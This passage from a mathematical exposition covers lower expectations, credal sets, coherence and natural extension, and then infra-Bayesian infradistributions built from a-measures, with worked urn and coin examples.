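- Scaling: h(af) = a·h(f) for every number a ≥ 0.

Some authors require scaling only for a > 0. The case a = 0 then follows, because h(0) = h(2·0) = 2h(0), which is possible only if h(0) = 0.

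The lower expectation of a credal set meets these conditions. The bound holds because an average of payoffs can't be below the lowest payoff, and scaling holds because multiplying every payoff by a multiplies every expected payoff by a. For superadditivity, let P be the distribution that is worst for f + g. Under P, the expected payoff of f is at least h(f) and that of g is at least h(g), so their sum, h(f + g), is at least h(f) + h(g). It is strictly larger when no single distribution is worst for both f and g, as with bets on black and yellow.

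Several other properties follow from the three conditions:

- The buying price never exceeds the selling price. By superadditivity, 0 = h(f + (−f)) ≥ h(f) + h(−f), so h(f) ≤ −h(−f).
- A constant payoff c is worth c. The bound gives h(c) ≥ c and h(−c) ≥ −c, and the previous property then gives h(c) ≤ −h(−c) ≤ c.
- Adding a constant adds the same amount to the value, so h(f + c) = h(f) + c. Superadditivity gives h(f + c) ≥ h(f) + c. Applying it again to f = (f + c) + (−c) gives h(f) ≥ h(f + c) − c, which is the opposite inequality.
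- h is monotone, which means that if g pays at least as much as f on every outcome, then h(g) ≥ h(f). To see this, write g as f + (g − f). Then h(g) ≥ h(f) + h(g − f), and h(g − f) is at least the lowest payoff of g − f, which is not negative.
- h is concave, which means that h(αf + (1 − α)g) ≥ αh(f) + (1 − α)h(g) for every α between 0 and 1. Superadditivity splits the left-hand side into h(αf) + h((1 − α)g), and scaling takes out the factors.

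Concavity expresses the preference for hedging that Gilboa and Schmeidler assumed as an axiom. It also ensures that the doctor's coin toss has a lower expectation of at least 0.425. Infradistributions keep monotonicity and concavity but drop scaling.

### What each condition rules out

An agent that breaks the bound can turn down free money. Suppose h(f) = 2·min f − max f, which satisfies superadditivity and scaling. A ticket that pays 1 on red and nothing otherwise then has a value of −1. The agent would refuse this ticket as a gift, even with 0.50 added, although the two together always pay at least 0.50.

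Other functionals that break the bound lead to a sure loss, which is a set of trades that loses money on every outcome. Suppose h(f) is the sum of the payoffs on the three colours. This h also satisfies superadditivity and scaling, but it assigns a value of −3, below the bound, to a guaranteed payoff of −1. It assigns a value of 3 to a guaranteed payoff of 1, so the agent would pay 2.90 for something sure to pay 1.

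An agent breaks superadditivity if it uses the urn's upper expectation as its buying price. It would pay almost 2/3 each for a bet on black and a bet on yellow. Together the bets cost nearly 4/3 and pay at most 1, so the agent loses about 1/3 if the ball is black or yellow and about 4/3 if it is red. The upper expectation satisfies the bound and scaling, so those two conditions alone don't rule it out.

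A functional can satisfy the bound and superadditivity but fail scaling. Suppose an agent assigns equal probabilities to the three colours and values each bet at its expected payoff minus a fixed fee of 1, or at its lowest payoff if that is higher. Its functional is h(f) = max(min f, E_p(f) − 1). The agent values a ticket that pays 9 on red at 2, because the expected payoff is 3, but values a ticket that pays 1 on red at 0. It will pay nearly 2 for the equivalent of nine small tickets, or about 0.22 each, but nothing for one.

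The fee can't cause a sure loss, because the agent never pays more than the expected payoff. The fee is an inconsistency only if each unit of payoff is worth the same to the agent, however many the agent already has. This is roughly true of money when the stakes are small compared with what the person owns, which is why Miranda gives the contestant in his main example 50,000 euros of earlier winnings.

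The contestant, Jack, is about to draw a ball from an urn of unknown composition. The main prize is 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. The bonus prize is nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. If Jack pays 5,000 for the main prize and 5,500 for the bonus, he spends 10,500 and can win at most 10,000, so these prices lead to a sure loss.

Jack then lowers his price for the bonus to 4,000 and decides to sell it only for more than 6,000. No combination of these trades is a sure loss, but the prices are still inconsistent.

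| Trade | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the main prize for 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −5,000 |
| Sell the bonus for 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −4,000 |

Selling the bonus for 5,000 is at least as good as buying the main prize for 5,000, whatever colour Jack draws. Since he will buy the main prize at any price below 5,000, he should also sell the bonus at any price above 5,000, so his limit of 6,000 is a mistake. Coherence excludes errors of this kind as well as sure losses.

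Coherence is still a weak requirement, because it constrains how an agent's prices relate to each other and not how they relate to the evidence. An agent that values every bet at its lowest payoff is coherent even after watching a coin land heads half the time in a million tosses. Miranda defends coherence as a necessary condition for rational reasoning, but reports that Walley accepted it may be too weak to characterise such reasoning fully.

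### From prices back to a credal set

Nobody can list a price for every payoff function, so in practice an agent states a few judgements as lower bounds on particular payoff functions and works out the rest. The table below adapts some of Wheeler's translations. E, F and G each stand for both an event and the bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

| Judgement | Condition on h |
|---|---|
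| E is at least as likely as not | h(E) ≥ 1/2 |
| E is at least as likely as F | h(E − F) ≥ 0 |
| E is at least twice as likely as F | h(E − 2F) ≥ 0 |
| The odds against E are at least 3 to 1 | h(−E) ≥ −1/4 |
| Given G, E is at least as likely as F | h(G(E − F)) ≥ 0 |
| E has a probability of exactly 1/3 | h(E) = 1/3 and h(−E) = −1/3 |

Each stated price h(f) requires E_P(f) ≥ h(f), and the credal set consists of every distribution P that meets all these requirements. In the 90-ball urn, a price of 1/3 for the bet on red requires P(red) ≥ 1/3, and a price of −1/3 for the opposite side of that bet requires P(red) ≤ 1/3. Together, these two prices determine the whole credal set.

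If the stated prices involve a sure loss, no distribution satisfies all the constraints, so the set is empty. With Jack's original prices, the main prize has an expected payoff of at least 5,000 only if green is at least as likely as black. The bonus is then worth at most 5,000 on average, so no such distribution justifies a price of 5,500. If the prices avoid a sure loss, the set is not empty, and minimising the expected payoff over it gives every payoff function a coherent value. Walley calls this step natural extension.

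Natural extension can also raise a price. Jack's revised prices of 5,000 and 4,000 add up to 9,000 for both prizes together. Together, the prizes pay 10,000 on green or red and 9,000 on black. Black has a probability of at most 1/2, because green is at least as likely, so the lowest expected payoff is 9,500, and natural extension raises the combined price to that amount.

Jack's trades give the same answer without using probabilities. Buying the package for 9,500 leaves him with 500 on green, 500 on red and −500 on black. Buying a tenth of the main prize for 500 leaves him with 500 on green, 0 on red and −500 on black. If he would buy the tenth of the main prize, he should buy the package too.

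### Why the two definitions are equivalent

Credal sets and coherent lower expectations carry the same information if converting one to the other and back always returns the original. Walley's *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (1999) states that the correspondence is one-to-one in this sense. On a finite sample space, proving this takes only some geometry, because a distribution and a payoff function are both lists of numbers, one for each outcome.

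The lower expectation h of a credal set C assigns each payoff function f the minimum of E_P(f) over all P in C, so every P in C satisfies E_P(f) ≥ h(f) for all f. The remaining step is to show that every distribution Q outside C violates this inequality for some f.

Let P* be the member of C closest to Q, which exists because C is closed, and let f(x) = P*(x) − Q(x). No member of C gives f a lower expected payoff than P*. If some P did, moving a short way from P* towards P would get closer to Q. The move would stay inside C because C is convex, so P* would not be the closest member. Therefore h(f) = E_{P*}(f), which exceeds E_Q(f) by the squared distance from Q to P*, so Q fails the test for f. The distributions that give f the expected payoff h(f) form a flat surface, called a separating hyperplane, with Q strictly on one side and no member of C on that side.

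For example, suppose Q gives red a probability of 1/2 and the other colours 1/4 each. The closest member of the urn's credal set gives each colour 1/3. Subtracting Q from that member and multiplying by 12 gives a payoff function f that is −2 on red and 1 on black or yellow. Its expected payoff under Q is −1/2, which is less than h(f) = −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, so Q is not in the set.

Now let h be any functional that satisfies the bound, superadditivity and scaling. For each payoff function f₀, we need to find a distribution P with E_P(f) ≥ h(f) for every f and E_P(f₀) = h(f₀).

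1. Let K be the set of all payoff functions g with h(g) ≥ 0. Superadditivity and scaling imply that sums and positive multiples of members of K are also in K, so K is convex.
2. Let g₀ = f₀ − h(f₀). Then h(g₀) = 0, so g₀ is in K. Subtracting any positive constant, however small, makes the value negative, so g₀ is on the boundary of K.
3. A convex set has a flat surface touching it at each boundary point, with the whole set on one side. So there are weights w(x), not all zero, for which the weighted sum Σ w(x)g(x) is at its lowest over K when g = g₀.
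4. This lowest value is 0. It can't be positive, because the payoff 0 is in K. It can't be negative, because 2g₀ is also in K and would give a sum twice as negative.
5. By the bound, K contains the bet that pays 1 on a single outcome x and nothing otherwise. Its weighted sum is w(x), so w(x) is not negative. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into a probability distribution P.
6. For any f, the payoff function f − h(f) is in K, so E_P(f) ≥ h(f). For f₀ the two sides are equal, because the weighted sum of g₀ is 0.

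Every value of h is therefore the lowest expected payoff over the distributions that pass the test, and these distributions form a closed convex set.

On an infinite sample space, the correspondence still holds for bounded payoff functions, but the "distributions" may be only finitely additive (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2017, *Axiomatising Incomplete Preferences through Sets of Desirable Gambles*). The probabilities of exclusive events then add up correctly over finitely many events but perhaps not over infinitely many. Infra-Bayesianism keeps to ordinary distributions by using continuous payoff functions and requiring compactness.

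### Why probabilities of events are not enough

Two different credal sets can give every event the same lower probability. They then also give every event the same upper probability, because the upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its complement. So the lowest and highest probabilities of events don't always determine a credal set, whereas with a single distribution, the probabilities of events determine every expected payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's claim that the lower probability "tells us all we need to know about your belief state" is right in that upper probabilities add nothing, but it is too strong for credal sets in general.

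The probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 can be assigned to three outcomes in six ways. These six distributions are the corners of a hexagon. Three of them, which differ only by rotating the probabilities among the outcomes, are the corners of a triangle inside it. The function f equals 2 on outcome 1, 1 on outcome 2 and 0 on outcome 3.

| Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Corner of | Expected payoff of f |
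|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | Both | 4/3 |
| 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Both | 5/6 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | Both | 5/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | Hexagon only | 7/6 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Hexagon only | 7/6 |
| 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Hexagon only | 2/3 |

In both sets, each outcome has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and each pair of outcomes between 1/2 and 5/6. But the lower expectation of f is 2/3 on the hexagon and 5/6 on the triangle. Given a choice between f and a certain 3/4, an agent that follows the worst-case rule would take f if its credal set is the triangle, and the certain 3/4 if its credal set is the hexagon.

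The difference comes from superadditivity. The payoff f is the sum of a bet on outcome 1 and a bet on "outcome 1 or 2", whose lower probabilities are 1/6 and 1/2, so h(f) must be at least 2/3. It equals 2/3 only if one distribution gives both events their lowest probabilities. The hexagon contains such a distribution, shown in the last row of the table, but the triangle does not. If the belief were a single distribution, h(f) would always equal the sum of the two bets' values.

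Wheeler gives a similar example of a tossed soup can, which can land on its top, bottom or side, and credits Peter Williams with making the general observation in 1976. A football example from Walley shows how easily the problem arises. Someone judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The credal set is a triangle. At one corner, a win and a draw are equally likely and a loss is impossible. At another, a win has probability 1/2, and a draw and a loss have probability 1/4 each. At the third, all three results are equally likely. A bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw has a lower expectation of 0.

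The person might report only the resulting ranges of probability, which are 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw, and 0 to 1/3 for a loss. These ranges also allow a probability of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw, and 1/6 for a loss, which makes a draw more likely than a win. The lower expectation of the bet then falls to −1/6, because the ranges omit the judgement that a win is at least as likely as a draw.

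Even when the event probabilities determine the credal set, a standard formula can give the wrong lower expectation. Walley describes two tosses of a coin, each equally likely to land heads or tails, where the result of one toss may depend on the other in any way. The expected number of heads is 1 under every distribution in the credal set, so minimising over the set correctly gives a lower expectation of 1. The Choquet integral, a common way to compute expectations from lower probabilities, adds the lower probability of at least one head, 1/2, to the lower probability of two heads, 0, and gives 1/2. The matching calculation for the upper expectation gives 3/2. The formula fails because no single distribution makes both events as unlikely as possible.

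### Sets of desirable gambles

A set of desirable gambles can describe a belief in slightly more detail than a lower expectation does. This set, D, contains every payoff function that the agent strictly prefers to getting nothing. The usual rules are that D contains every payoff function that might gain and can't lose, excludes the zero payoff, and contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. The lower expectation h(f) is then the supremum of the prices c for which f − c is in D. The extra detail is which of the payoff functions with h(f) = 0 are in D. In the 90-ball urn, a bet that pays 2 on red and −1 on black or yellow has an expected payoff of 0 under every distribution in the credal set. One agent might want this bet, another might want the other side of it, and a third might want neither, so their sets of desirable gambles differ even though all three can have the same lower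 expectation. Zaffalon and Miranda point out that the extra detail helps an agent to choose between options with zero expectation and to update on an event of probability zero. It doesn't affect the choices of an agent that follows the worst-case rule, because that rule uses only the values of h.

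## Writing a belief as a set of a-measures

Infra-Bayesianism replaces the probability distributions in a credal set with slightly more general objects called a-measures. An a-measure is a pair (m, b). The first part, m, is a measure, which gives each outcome a weight of at least 0, as a probability distribution does, except that the weights can add up to any total. The second part, b, is a number that is also at least 0. If the weights add up to λ, dividing them by λ gives a probability distribution μ, so m = λμ. The a-measure values a payoff function f at

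m(f) + b = λE_μ(f) + b.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* calls λ the scale and b the offset. The offset is the value of a bet that never pays anything, and the scale is how much a bet's value rises if every payoff rises by 1. An ordinary probability distribution has scale 1 and offset 0.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an a-measure whose scale and offset add up to 1 describes a lottery. With probability b, the bet never takes place and the agent receives the best possible payoff, 1. With probability λ, the bet goes ahead and the outcome is drawn from μ. The definition also allows scales above 1, which can't be interpreted as probabilities.

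Consider an agent betting on a coin who knows only that the organiser has made one of two arrangements. Under one arrangement, the coin always lands heads. Under the other, the organiser calls the bet off half the time and pays the agent 1 anyway, and the rest of the time the coin lands tails. Write δ_heads for the distribution that makes heads certain and δ_tails for the one that makes tails certain. The two arrangements are then the a-measures (δ_heads, 0) and (½δ_tails, ½). The agent has no probabilities for the arrangements, so it values each bet at its worst case:

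h(f) = min(f(heads), ½f(tails) + ½).

A bet that pays 0.8 on heads and 0.2 on tails is worth 0.8 under the first arrangement and ½ × 0.2 + ½ = 0.6 under the second, so h(f) = 0.6.

### Building an infradistribution

Two a-measures are enough to determine h in this example, but many other sets give the same h. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets six conditions. Some exclude sets that don't give usable values. The others require the set to include a-measures that don't change any value, so that only one set is left for each h.

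**Nonempty.** An empty set contains no a-measure to value f, so there is no worst case.

The set is **closed**, which ensures that a lowest value exists, as with credal sets. If a set contains (δ_heads, b) for every b > 0 but not (δ_heads, 0), closing it adds (δ_heads, 0), which gives f the value f(heads).

**Convex.** A mixture of two a-measures mixes their measures and their offsets with the same weights, and its value for f is the average of their values. Adding mixtures therefore can't lower the minimum, for the same reason that taking the convex hull of a set of distributions can't. In the coin example, the mixtures form a segment from (δ_heads, 0) to (½δ_tails, ½), consisting of the a-measures

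((1 − s)δ_heads + (s/2)δ_tails, s/2), for s between 0 and 1.

The midpoint, s = ½, has a scale of ¾ and an offset of ¼. Its value for the bet above is ½ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.2 + ¼ = 0.7, halfway between 0.8 and 0.6.

The set must be **upper-complete**, meaning that if it contains (m, b), it also contains (m, b + c) for every c > 0. Raising the offset raises the value of every bet by the same amount, so the new a-measure is never the worst case. Without this condition, two people who agree about every bet could have different sets. In the coin example, one could include (δ_heads, 0.3) and the other could leave it out. Adding all the a-measures with raised offsets is called taking the upper completion. To find the worst case, it is enough to check the minimal points, whose offsets cannot be lowered without leaving the set. In the coin example these are the points on the segment, and minimising over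 them gives every value of h.

The set is **bounded**, meaning that some number L is at least as large as every scale in it. If every payoff changes by at most d, then each a-measure's value changes by at most Ld, and so does the lowest value. The a-measures (λδ_heads, 1/(4λ)) for every λ > 0 form an unbounded set. For a bet that pays x on heads, with x between 0 and 1, the greatest lower bound of their values λx + 1/(4λ) is √x. A payoff of 0.0001 is then worth 0.01, a hundred times as much, and smaller payoffs give even larger ratios. If x is even slightly negative, the values have no lower bound, because λ can be arbitrarily large.

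A set is **normalised** if h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for the bets that always pay those amounts. This means that the lowest offset b among its a-measures is 0 and the lowest value of λ + b is 1. The condition removes differences that are only a change of units. The set in the coin example is already normalised, because every point on the segment has λ + b = 1 and the endpoint for heads has an offset of 0.

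Any two different sets that meet all six conditions assign different values to at least one payoff function. Kosoy and Appel call the theorems behind this fairly elementary, and suspect that someone in convex analysis had already proved more general versions.

### Normalising a set

A set that meets the other conditions can usually be normalised in two steps. First subtract h(0) from every offset, which is as far as the offsets can all fall without one of them becoming negative. Then divide every measure and every offset by h(1) − h(0):

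(m, b) becomes (m, b − h(0)) / (h(1) − h(0)).

Suppose the coin bet is part of a larger game, which pays a fixed 0.2 plus 0.4 times what the agent receives from the bet. The two arrangements become (0.4δ_heads, 0.2) and (0.2δ_tails, 0.4), so h(0) = 0.2 and h(1) = 0.6. Subtracting 0.2 from the offsets and dividing by 0.4 gives back (δ_heads, 0) and (½δ_tails, ½). Every value v becomes (v − 0.2)/0.4, so the agent ranks its options in the same order as before, just as when economists rescale a utility function.

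If a set has only one minimal point (λμ, b) and λ > 0, normalising it gives (μ, 0), an ordinary probability distribution. For the urn, an a-measure with λ = ½ and b = ¼ values the bet on red at 5/12. Normalising turns this into (5/12 − 1/4)/(1/2) = 1/3, the usual probability of red. Scale and offset therefore affect the result only when they differ between a-measures in the same set. If all the minimal points have the same scale and offset, normalising produces a credal set.

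The procedure fails when h(0) = h(1), because it then divides by zero. This happens when the set contains an a-measure (0, b), with no weight on any outcome, and no offset in the set is below b. One example is the segment from (0, 0.3) to (½δ_heads, 0.4). Every bet with payoffs between 0 and 1 then has a worst-case value of 0.3, so the agent's choice makes no difference. Conditioning an ordinary probability distribution on an event of probability zero fails in the same way, because no probability is left to rescale.

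### Why no credal set gives the same values

A lower expectation satisfies scaling, so halving every payoff halves its value. It also increases by c when every payoff increases by c. The coin example breaks both rules.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Value under (δ_heads, 0) | Value under (½δ_tails, ½) | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Half of f | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
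| f plus 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Half of f is worth 0.4, not the 0.3 that scaling would give. Halving the payoffs doesn't halve the guaranteed ½, so the worst case switches from the second arrangement to the first. Adding 0.2 to every payoff raises the value by only 0.1, because under the second arrangement the agent receives the extra amount only half the time. A credal set's lower expectation always halves when the payoffs are halved, and always rises by 0.2 when every payoff does, so no credal set on {heads, tails} gives this h.

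A credal set could express the same belief on a larger sample space. If "called off" is a third outcome, on which every bet pays 1, the two arrangements are ordinary distributions over heads, tails and called off. This works for any a-measure whose scale and offset add up to 1, but it can't represent a scale above 1. For example, the a-measures (2μ, 0) and (0, 1) together give h(f) = min(2E_μ(f), 1) and meet the normalisation condition. An agent with this belief doubles small expected payoffs and treats all bets with an expected payoff above ½ as equally good.

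Superadditivity also fails. Half of f is worth 0.4, so two copies valued separately are worth 0.8, but together they make up f, which is worth only 0.6. An agent that paid up to h for each ticket, as in Walley's theory, would make bad trades. An infradistribution therefore doesn't give prices that the agent can add across bets. The payoff function has to include everything the agent will receive, so that its value includes the offset only once.

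Because h is still concave and h(0) = 0, scaling can fail in only one direction. Half of f is an equal mixture of f and a bet that pays nothing, so it is worth at least half as much as f. A certain payoff c between 0 and 1 is a mixture of a certain 1 and a certain 0, so it is worth at least c. Together with monotonicity, this means that a bet with payoffs in that range is worth at least its lowest payoff, as the bound on lower expectations requires.

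### Legendre–Fenchel duality

Infradistributions have a functional form, just as credal sets do. On a finite sample space, each infradistribution corresponds to exactly one functional h that is monotone, concave, normalised and Lipschitz. Lipschitz means that, for some number L, changing every payoff by at most d changes the value of h by at most Ld. Converting either form into the other and back returns the original.

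Going from a set H to a functional means taking the lowest value:

h(f) = min (m(f) + b), over all (m, b) in H.

Going from h back to a set means collecting every a-measure whose values never fall below those of h. For a given measure m, the offset b has to be large enough that m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff function f, so the condition is

b ≥ sup (h(f) − m(f)), over all payoff functions f.

Here sup is the least upper bound. The right-hand side is the minimal offset for m. If it is infinite, the set contains no a-measure with measure m. Up to sign changes, this formula is the Legendre–Fenchel transform, a standard tool of convex analysis, and the correspondence is named after it.

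The formula recovers the coin example's segment from its functional. Take the measure with weight ½ on heads and ¼ on tails, and a bet that pays x on heads and y on tails. The offset has to be at least

min(x, ½y + ½) − ½x − ¼y.

The smaller of two numbers is at most their average, which here is ½x + ¼y + ¼, so an offset of ¼ is always enough. When x = ½y + ½, the two numbers are equal, so no smaller offset is enough. The minimal offset is therefore ¼, which matches the midpoint of the segment.

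The fair coin puts weight ½ on each side. If a bet f pays −49 on heads and −99 on tails, then h(f) = −49, while the fair coin's expected payoff is −74. The offset must therefore be at least 25. Larger losses require larger offsets without limit, so the set contains no a-measure with the fair coin's distribution.

The conversion from h to a set and back works because h is concave. At any payoff function f₀, some flat surface touches the graph of h and never goes below it. The height of this surface at f is m(f) + b, for some weights m and some number b. The other properties of h then ensure that (m, b) is an a-measure with a bounded scale:

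- If an outcome had a negative weight, raising its payoff far enough would bring the surface below h, because h is monotone and cannot fall when a payoff rises. So every weight is at least 0.
- The height of the surface at f = 0 is b. It can't be below h(0), which is 0, so b is at least 0.
- Lowering every payoff by c lowers the surface by λc and lowers h by at most Lc. If λ were greater than L, the surface would eventually drop below h. So λ is at most L.

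Each value of h is therefore the value of some a-measure in the set, and no a-measure in the set gives a lower one.

| Condition on the set | Property of the functional |
|---|---|
| Convex | Concave |
| No negative weights | Monotone |
| Scales at most L | Lipschitz with constant L |
| Lowest offset is 0 | h(0) = 0 |
| Lowest value of λ + b is 1 | h(1) = 1 |

As a qualification to the first row, the minimum of any collection of functions m(f) + b is concave, even if the collection is not convex. The set has to be convex, closed and upper-complete to be recovered exactly from h.

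Written as a functional, an ordinary probability distribution satisfies the same conditions as an infradistribution, except that it is linear, not just concave. Kosoy and Appel say this is why so much of probability theory has a counterpart for infradistributions. They usually define a new operation on functionals first, because the formula is short, and then work out what it does to the sets.

### Combining beliefs with and without probabilities

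Mixing beliefs is one such operation. If an agent gives probability w to one infradistribution h₁ and 1 − w to another, h₂, its value for f is w·h₁(f) + (1 − w)·h₂(f). The corresponding set contains every a-measure made by mixing one from h₁'s set with one from h₂'s, using weights w and 1 − w. In the game, Murphy picks the worst a-measure from each of the two sets but can't change the weights.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* calls this a classical mixture and contrasts it with a Knightian mixture, which is the unweighted union of the sets. The value of a Knightian mixture is the lower of h₁(f) and h₂(f). Suppose one belief is that the coin will certainly land heads and the other that it will certainly land tails. Their classical mixture with equal weights is the fair coin, while their Knightian mixture has the same values as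 the set of all distributions on heads and tails.

The two operations can also be nested, for example by mixing the two-arrangement belief and an ordinary fair coin with equal probabilities. A bet that pays 0.8 on heads and 0.2 on tails has value 0.6 under the two-arrangement belief and 0.5 under the fair coin, so its value under the mixture is 0.55. In the set representation, mixing the fair coin with each endpoint of the segment gives (¾δ_heads + ¼δ_tails, 0) and (¼δ_heads + ½δ_tails, ¼). The bet's values under these a-measures are 0.65 and 0.55, and the lower one matches the value from the functional.

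The program by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues stores only the corners of the set of minimal points, because every other minimal point is a mixture of them. It therefore stores two a-measures for the coin example, although the infradistribution contains infinitely many.

### The two published versions

Kosoy and Appel have published two definitions of an infradistribution. Both definitions give the same values for the coin example when payoffs are between 0 and 1, but they represent it by different sets.

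| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff functions | Continuous, with values from 0 to 1 | All bounded continuous functions |
| Sample spaces | Compact metric spaces | Polish spaces |
| Members of the set | Sa-measures | A-measures |
| Upper completion | Adds any sa-measure to a member | Raises a member's offset |
| Continuity of h | Uniformly continuous, with Lipschitz as an optional extra | Lipschitz, with compact almost-support |

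The conditions so far are those of the later version, for a finite sample space. In the earlier version, the set contains sa-measures. An sa-measure is a pair (m, b) in which m may have negative weights, but the offset b must be at least the sum of their absolute values. This ensures that m(f) + b is never negative when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For example, (−½δ_heads, ½) gives f the value ½(1 − f(heads)).

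Restricting payoffs to this range makes more a-measures redundant. If the set contains (δ_heads, 0), then (½δ_heads, ½) is redundant, because ½f(heads) + ½ is at least f(heads) whenever f(heads) is at most 1. Getting from the first point to the second requires adding (−½δ_heads, ½), which is an sa-measure but not an a-measure because its weight on heads is negative. The earlier version therefore needs negative weights to describe everything that can be added without changing a value, even though all its minimal points must be ordinary a-measures.

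In the later version, payoffs can exceed 1, so (½δ_heads, ½) is no longer redundant. If f(heads) = 3, then (δ_heads, 0) gives 3 and (½δ_heads, ½) gives 2. Now only raising the offset is certain to leave every worst case unchanged. Minimal points are also much easier to find, because one only has to lower the offset as far as possible while keeping the a-measure in the set.

The earlier version also allows some functionals that the later one rules out, such as the square-root example. This functional is uniformly continuous for payoffs between 0 and 1, so the earlier version counts it as an infradistribution, though not as a "bounded" one. The later version excludes it because its values for negative payoffs are not finite.

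A Polish space can be given a distance under which every Cauchy sequence converges to a point in the space, and it has a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. Every compact metric space is Polish, but so are the whole numbers and the real line, which the earlier version doesn't cover. On these larger spaces, h must also have compact almost-support. This means that for every ε > 0, there is a compact subset of X such that if two payoff functions agree on it and differ by at most d elsewhere, the values h gives them differ by at most εd. Together with the Lipschitz condition, this implies that all the measures in the corresponding set of a-measures lie in a single compact set of measures.

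Compact almost-support limits how much Knightian uncertainty a belief can contain. Suppose an agent knows only that the outcome is a positive whole number. A bet that always pays 1 has a worst-case value of 1, while a bet that pays 1 up to some number N and nothing beyond it has a worst-case value of 0. The two bets agree up to N, however large N is, so this belief is not an infradistribution. If the agent also knows that the mean is at most 10, the probability of a number above 1,000 is less than 1%. Bets that agree up to 1,000 and differ by at most 1 beyond it then have values within 0.01 of each other. The same argument works for any other ε with a suitable cutoff, so this belief qualifies.

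Kosoy and Appel made the change mainly because several operations on infradistributions work much better with unrestricted payoffs. One is the supremum, which combines the information in two infradistributions. Appel spent a month trying to make the restricted version behave well with such operations before giving up. The restriction was also awkward for a theory meant to generalise probability theory, which often deals with payoffs outside the range from 0 to 1.

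The change made the normalisation rule harder to justify. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, setting h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 fixes the values of the worst and best possible bets. If payoffs can be anything, there is no reason to fix the value of 1 rather than, say, 10. In the coin example, a certain payoff of 0.6 is worth 0.6, but a certain payoff of 3 is worth ½ × 3 + ½ = 2, and a certain payoff of 10 is worth 5.5. Concavity and the two fixed values allow a certain payoff above 1 to be worth less than itself, but never more. The problem doesn't arise for an agent whose payoffs always lie between 0 and 1, but such an agent also has no use for the later version's extra values.

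Another drawback is that isotonic infradistributions, which are closely related to methods for scoring forecasts, behave well only in the earlier version. Neither version covers discontinuous payoffs. Kosoy and Appel think the theory could probably include them, but the measures would then have to be only finitely additive, as in the general theory of lower expectations on infinite spaces.

The later version is the better default for general mathematical work, while the earlier one is enough for an agent with bounded utility on a compact space. Readers need to check which one a theorem uses, especially if it involves minimal points. Diffractor and Vanessa no longer recommend their original sequence of posts as an introduction because its notation is obsolete, but it contains some results that appear nowhere else.

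### Infradistributions as fuzzy properties

A credal set can be read as the claim that the true distribution is one of its members. The meaning of a set of a-measures with different scales and offsets is less obvious. Kosoy interprets such a set through what the agent's valuation guarantees. With a credal set, a bet's expected payoff is at least its lower expectation if the true distribution is in the set, and nothing is guaranteed otherwise. For a general infradistribution, the guarantee depends on the true distribution.

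The definition of h shows how. If (λμ, b) is in the set and λ is above 0, then λE_μ(f) + b is at least h(f). Rearranging gives

E_μ(f) ≥ (h(f) − b)/λ.

This is a lower bound on the expected payoff if μ is the true distribution. In the coin example, if the true probability of tails is t, the matching point on the segment has scale 1/(1 + t) and offset t/(1 + t). For the bet that pays 0.8 on heads and 0.2 on tails, h(f) = 0.6, so the bound is 0.6 − 0.4t.

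| True probability of tails | Scale | Offset | Guaranteed expected payoff | Actual expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ½ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the agent's belief is instead the credal set of all distributions that give tails a probability of at most ½, the lower expectation of the same bet is 0.5. This guarantee is the same for every distribution in the set and disappears as soon as the probability of tails exceeds ½, whereas the guarantee in the table weakens gradually as tails becomes more likely.

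Kosoy therefore describes a general infradistribution as a fuzzy property of the true distribution. Things can belong to a fuzzy set by degrees, whereas they are either in or out of a crisp set, hence the name "crisp infradistribution". In the coin example, the property is roughly "the coin lands heads". The scale is a natural measure of how well a distribution fits this property, falling from 1 when heads is certain to ½ when tails is certain. Kosoy adds that, for some classes of infradistributions, one can formally assign each distribution a degree of membership, so that the infradistribution is literally a fuzzy set of distributions.

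## Testing which definition a belief needs

An infradistribution can express every belief that a credal set can, and others besides, but it is harder to work with. A short test shows whether a belief needs one:

1. List the a-measures that define the belief.
2. Discard any that isn't a minimal point, which means that the same measure with a lower offset is also in the set, perhaps as a mixture of the others.
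3. Read off the scale λ and the offset b of each a-measure that remains.

If every a-measure (λμ, b) listed for a belief has λ = 1 and b = 0, the belief is crisp, and a credal set or a lower expectation can fully express it. Otherwise, expressing it requires a-measures, though perhaps only a restricted kind. Kosoy and Appel define several classes of infradistribution by the pattern that λ and b follow. For a belief written as a functional h, the test is instead whether h satisfies an identity.

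| Class | Minimal points | Identity for h | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | b = 0 | h(af) = a·h(f) for a ≥ 0 | A set of measures with no guaranteed payoffs |
| Cohomogeneous | λ + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) for a ≥ 0 | A set of lotteries that may call the bet off and pay 1 |
| C-additive | λ = 1 | h(c) = c for every number c | A set of probability distributions, each with its own guaranteed payoff |
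| Crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) for every c and a ≥ 0 | A credal set |
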